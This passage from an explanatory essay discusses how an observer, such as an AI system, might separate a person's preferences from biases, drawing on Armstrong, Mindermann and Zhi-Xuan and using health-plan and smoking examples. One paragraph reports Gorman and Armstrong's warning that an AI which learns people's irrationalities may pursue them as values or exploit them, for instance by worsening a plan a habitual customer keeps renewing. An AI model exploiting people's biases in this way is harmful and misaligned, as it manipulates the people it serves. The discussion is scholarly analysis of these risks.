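*Preferences and biases, the information argument*, a short online post, restates the case in terms of information. Preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does, so an observer needs extra information to infer them. Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, illustrates this with a person bidding for milk or dark chocolate in a second-price auction. The winner pays the second-highest bid, so her best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to her. If she bids €2 more for milk, she may prefer it by €2, or she may prefer it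 by €5 and have a bias worth €3 towards dark. Her bids reveal only the €2 difference, which isn't enough to determine both her preference and her bias.

One reply to the post disputes the premise that the reasonable pair is more complex, on the grounds that human behaviour contains a great deal of information. The answer is that the hypothesis "people are always fully rational and always do what they want" explains all of that behaviour and is simpler than any explanation that includes biases.

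A related objection is that an observer doesn't have to rely on choices alone, because people also say what they want and psychologists have written about biases. Armstrong (2020) replies in *Learning human preferences* that speaking and writing are behaviour too. An observer could predict every sentence in a psychology paper and still treat the paper as something people write for effect, like a dishonest politician's speech. To use the paper as evidence, the observer first has to know roughly what a preference is.

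In Armstrong's optimistic case, a few labelled examples, such as "anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational", would be enough for an algorithm to interpret the rest of the literature. In his pessimistic case, preferences and biases are too entangled for that. He argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and quite unlike hindsight bias or racial bias, so an algorithm might misclassify it. He does not claim to know which case holds. In the exchange about the information argument, someone asks whether a system would have the right assumptions if it were told to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. The reply is that it would not, though this would probably come closer than other approaches.

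Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. The smoker who accepts eight cigarettes out of ten may disapprove of every one. If she wants the same things when she smokes and when she judges her smoking, the difference must come from a bias in her behaviour or her judgment. Her judgment could be the biased one if she disapproves only because her doctor is listening. Martin accepts that the method would still need some labelled examples.

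Observers could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from an appendix to Mindermann and Armstrong's paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but her preferences are opposite. Someone who could follow her calculation would see whether she used the cards or Bob's manner, provided they knew which parts of the calculation represented each.

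Another reply is that people work out each other's wants every day, and often agree. This doesn't contradict any of the four premises. Mindermann and Armstrong accept that people can do this, and conclude that they must share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An algorithm could try to copy these assumptions from people. Armstrong warns that this may lead back to the same problem, because the part of the mind that interprets other people may be as hard to identify as the preferences themselves. People's agreement also has limits. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

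Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose replacing simplicity with a better constraint, the resource-rational assumption that people make good use of limited computation. They suggest that this may avoid non-identifiability. It does make the anti-rational planner implausible, since nobody would use scarce effort to find the worst option. Mindermann and Armstrong had already considered the idea, but thought it extremely difficult to carry out and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. The second objection is weaker for strategies that people learn through practice while pursuing their own goals.

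In the free-energy derivation, requiring a positive β excludes anti-rational and indifferent agents, but any utility function still fits the behaviour if the default can be chosen freely. The observer therefore also needs a theory of where defaults come from. Rational inattention provides one, because it requires the default weights to be optimal for the agent's prior. Resource rationality is then itself a normative assumption, though a better motivated one than a preference for short programs.

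The premise that behaviour comes from a planner and a reward is also open to doubt, since a brain may contain nothing that corresponds to either. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* compares the division to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we treat something as an agent with beliefs and goals to predict what it will do. We would take the "preference stance" to find out what someone wants so that we can help them get it. On this view, we can't tell which division is right from predictive success alone, and we also have to ask which one should guide our help.

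### Effort and habit

The information cost in the free-energy model might be an obstacle that keeps the woman from choosing the better plan, or it might be part of what she cares about, since she also values an evening without paperwork.

The table compares three ways of treating her in the earlier case, where the new plan is worth 1 more to her, β is 1 and her habit gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever plan she holds. The last column subtracts 1 for each nat by which her choice departs from her default.

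| Help | Chance of the new plan | Value if effort doesn't count | Value if effort counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 23% | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Make her compare the plans until she picks the new one nine times in ten | 90% | 0.90 | −0.86 |
| Enrol her in the new plan and let her switch back | 96% | 0.96 | 0.93 |

If only the first two options are possible, an adviser who ignores effort will make her compare the plans, and one who counts it will leave her alone. An adviser who counts effort can still try to reduce it. Reading both price lists and giving her a short summary helps her whether or not effort counts.

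Counting effort is a mistake if β describes only how erratic her choices are, not any burden she feels. The amount she would pay someone else to do the paperwork is better evidence of that burden than the choices an observer used to estimate β.

Enrolling her in the new plan looks best in both columns, but the table assumes that her habit isn't something she values. The model can also treat it as a preference, because

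Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/p0(x)] = Σ p(x) [U(x) + (1/β) ln p0(x)] − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln p(x)

The default is part of the cost on the left side and part of the utility on the right, where it represents a taste for the familiar. The two sides are equal for every p, so they predict the same choices. For the woman, this taste adds ln 9, or about 2.20, to the utility of keeping her present plan relative to switching.

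Now suppose she will leave the marketplace in two years and would stay in the new plan if the adviser enrolled her. If her habit is a bias, the move gains her 1 each year, or 2 in total, so the adviser should enrol her. If it is a taste, she loses 1.20 in the first year and gains 1 in the second, when the new plan has become the familiar one. That is a net loss of 0.20, so the adviser should leave her where she is.

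*The low cost of human preference incoherence* recommends caution in such cases, on the grounds that mistaking a bias for a preference is better than losing a real preference. That caution would serve this woman badly, because wrongly respecting the habit loses her 2, while wrongly overriding it loses her only 0.20. It makes more sense if she is leaving after one year, when wrongly respecting the habit would lose her 1 and wrongly overriding it would lose her 1.20.

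An observer who can separate a person's habits from her wants can also exploit those habits. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that an AI system trained on human behaviour may mistake irrationalities for values and pursue them, but also that a system that has learned people's irrationalities can exploit them. For example, an insurer who knew how strong the woman's habit was could make the old plan worse by another 1.20 before she became as likely to leave as to stay.

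### Choices, mistakes and the inner rational agent

Some economists try to judge what is good for people without deciding how their minds work. In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a criterion based on choices alone. Roughly, x is better for someone than y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances. Suppose the man in the canteen takes salad or pie, whichever is nearer the till, but never soup. The criterion then ranks both salad and pie above soup but doesn't rank them against each other. Bernheim and Rangel also allow an analyst to discard choices if other evidence shows that the person misunderstood the options. Suppose the woman picks the new plan whenever both prices are on the screen and renews the old one otherwise. The analyst can then rank the plans only by discarding the renewals she made without seeing both prices.

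The criterion requires no utility function and no β. But if taken literally, it cannot rank any options for a person who follows the logit rule, because such a person chooses each option some of the time. It also makes the normative assumption that choosing something is a sign that it is good for the chooser. Under the anti-rational explanation, all of its rankings would be reversed.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who treat departures from the conventional theory as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that this approach, which they call preference purification, implicitly assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, a picture they consider psychologically and philosophically problematic. If the free-energy model is taken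 as a description of the mind, it has the same structure, with the utility function as the inner agent and β and the default as the shell.

The criticism matters in the case of the man who takes the nearer dish because he has made no error of fact or logic, and there may be no answer to which dish he would prefer if position had no influence on him. The criticism is much weaker when someone is misinformed. A woman who doesn't know the price of the new plan would benefit from knowing it, and we can say this without imagining a perfectly rational woman inside her.

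*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. The paper argues that an account based on structural rationality can explain purification without an inner agent. For example, a smoker who wants to quit but keeps accepting cigarettes has conflicting attitudes, however she came to have them. But she could remove the conflict either by refusing cigarettes or by no longer wanting to quit, so coherence alone doesn't determine which attitude a helper should support.

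Sugden's alternative is to stop looking for hidden preferences. According to Collins's *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, Sugden wants to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, which judges arrangements by what people could agree to. For the health plans, this suggests that an adviser should show the woman both prices, make it easy to switch and leave the choice to her. The adviser can do this without classifying her habit, but it won't help her if she never opens the website.

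### Reasons behind preferences

Asking why someone wants something can sometimes show whether a habit is worth respecting. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that many of our values are instrumental to more basic ones, so we can infer some values from others. For example, he is confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in their bedroom, though he has never seen them near one, because a scorpion threatens their health, which almost everyone values. In his formula, an outcome's value is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to the expected value of other outcomes.

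One of his examples is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. Suppose flu is worth −10 to her, and she believes the vaccine lowers her risk from 20 to 5 percent. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.15 × 10, or 1.5, even if it has no intrinsic value. An observer who recorded only that she likes vaccination would not know that she would also welcome another way to avoid the flu, or that she would lose interest in a vaccine that didn't work.

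The woman with the health plan may be staying only to keep her doctor, in which case she loses her reason to stay once she learns that the new plan covers the same doctor. If she also likes not having to change, she still has a reason to stay. This method can't replace assumptions about rationality, because it assumes that people's values fit their beliefs and their other values. It can only extend what an observer already knows. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a helper should do when a value depends on a false belief, as with someone who smokes but wouldn't if he knew what smoking does to his health.

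Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values such as honesty, health or beauty, and the resulting ranking omits those reasons. Sometimes the values don't combine into a ranking. They describe someone who has to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without valuing them equally. If she did value them equally, an extra €100 for one option should decide it, but she could remain torn. The logit rule can't represent this gap in her preferences, and an observer who used it would infer equal utility from an even split in choices.

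They add that preferences change over time and conflict across contexts. They conclude that AI systems should follow norms that suit their roles and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. For an AI assistant, these are the standards of a good assistant. A good assistant would probably tell the woman about the cheaper plan and ask before enrolling her, whether her renewals came from habit or from taste. But to decide which of the many available plans to mention, it would still need to estimate what she wants.
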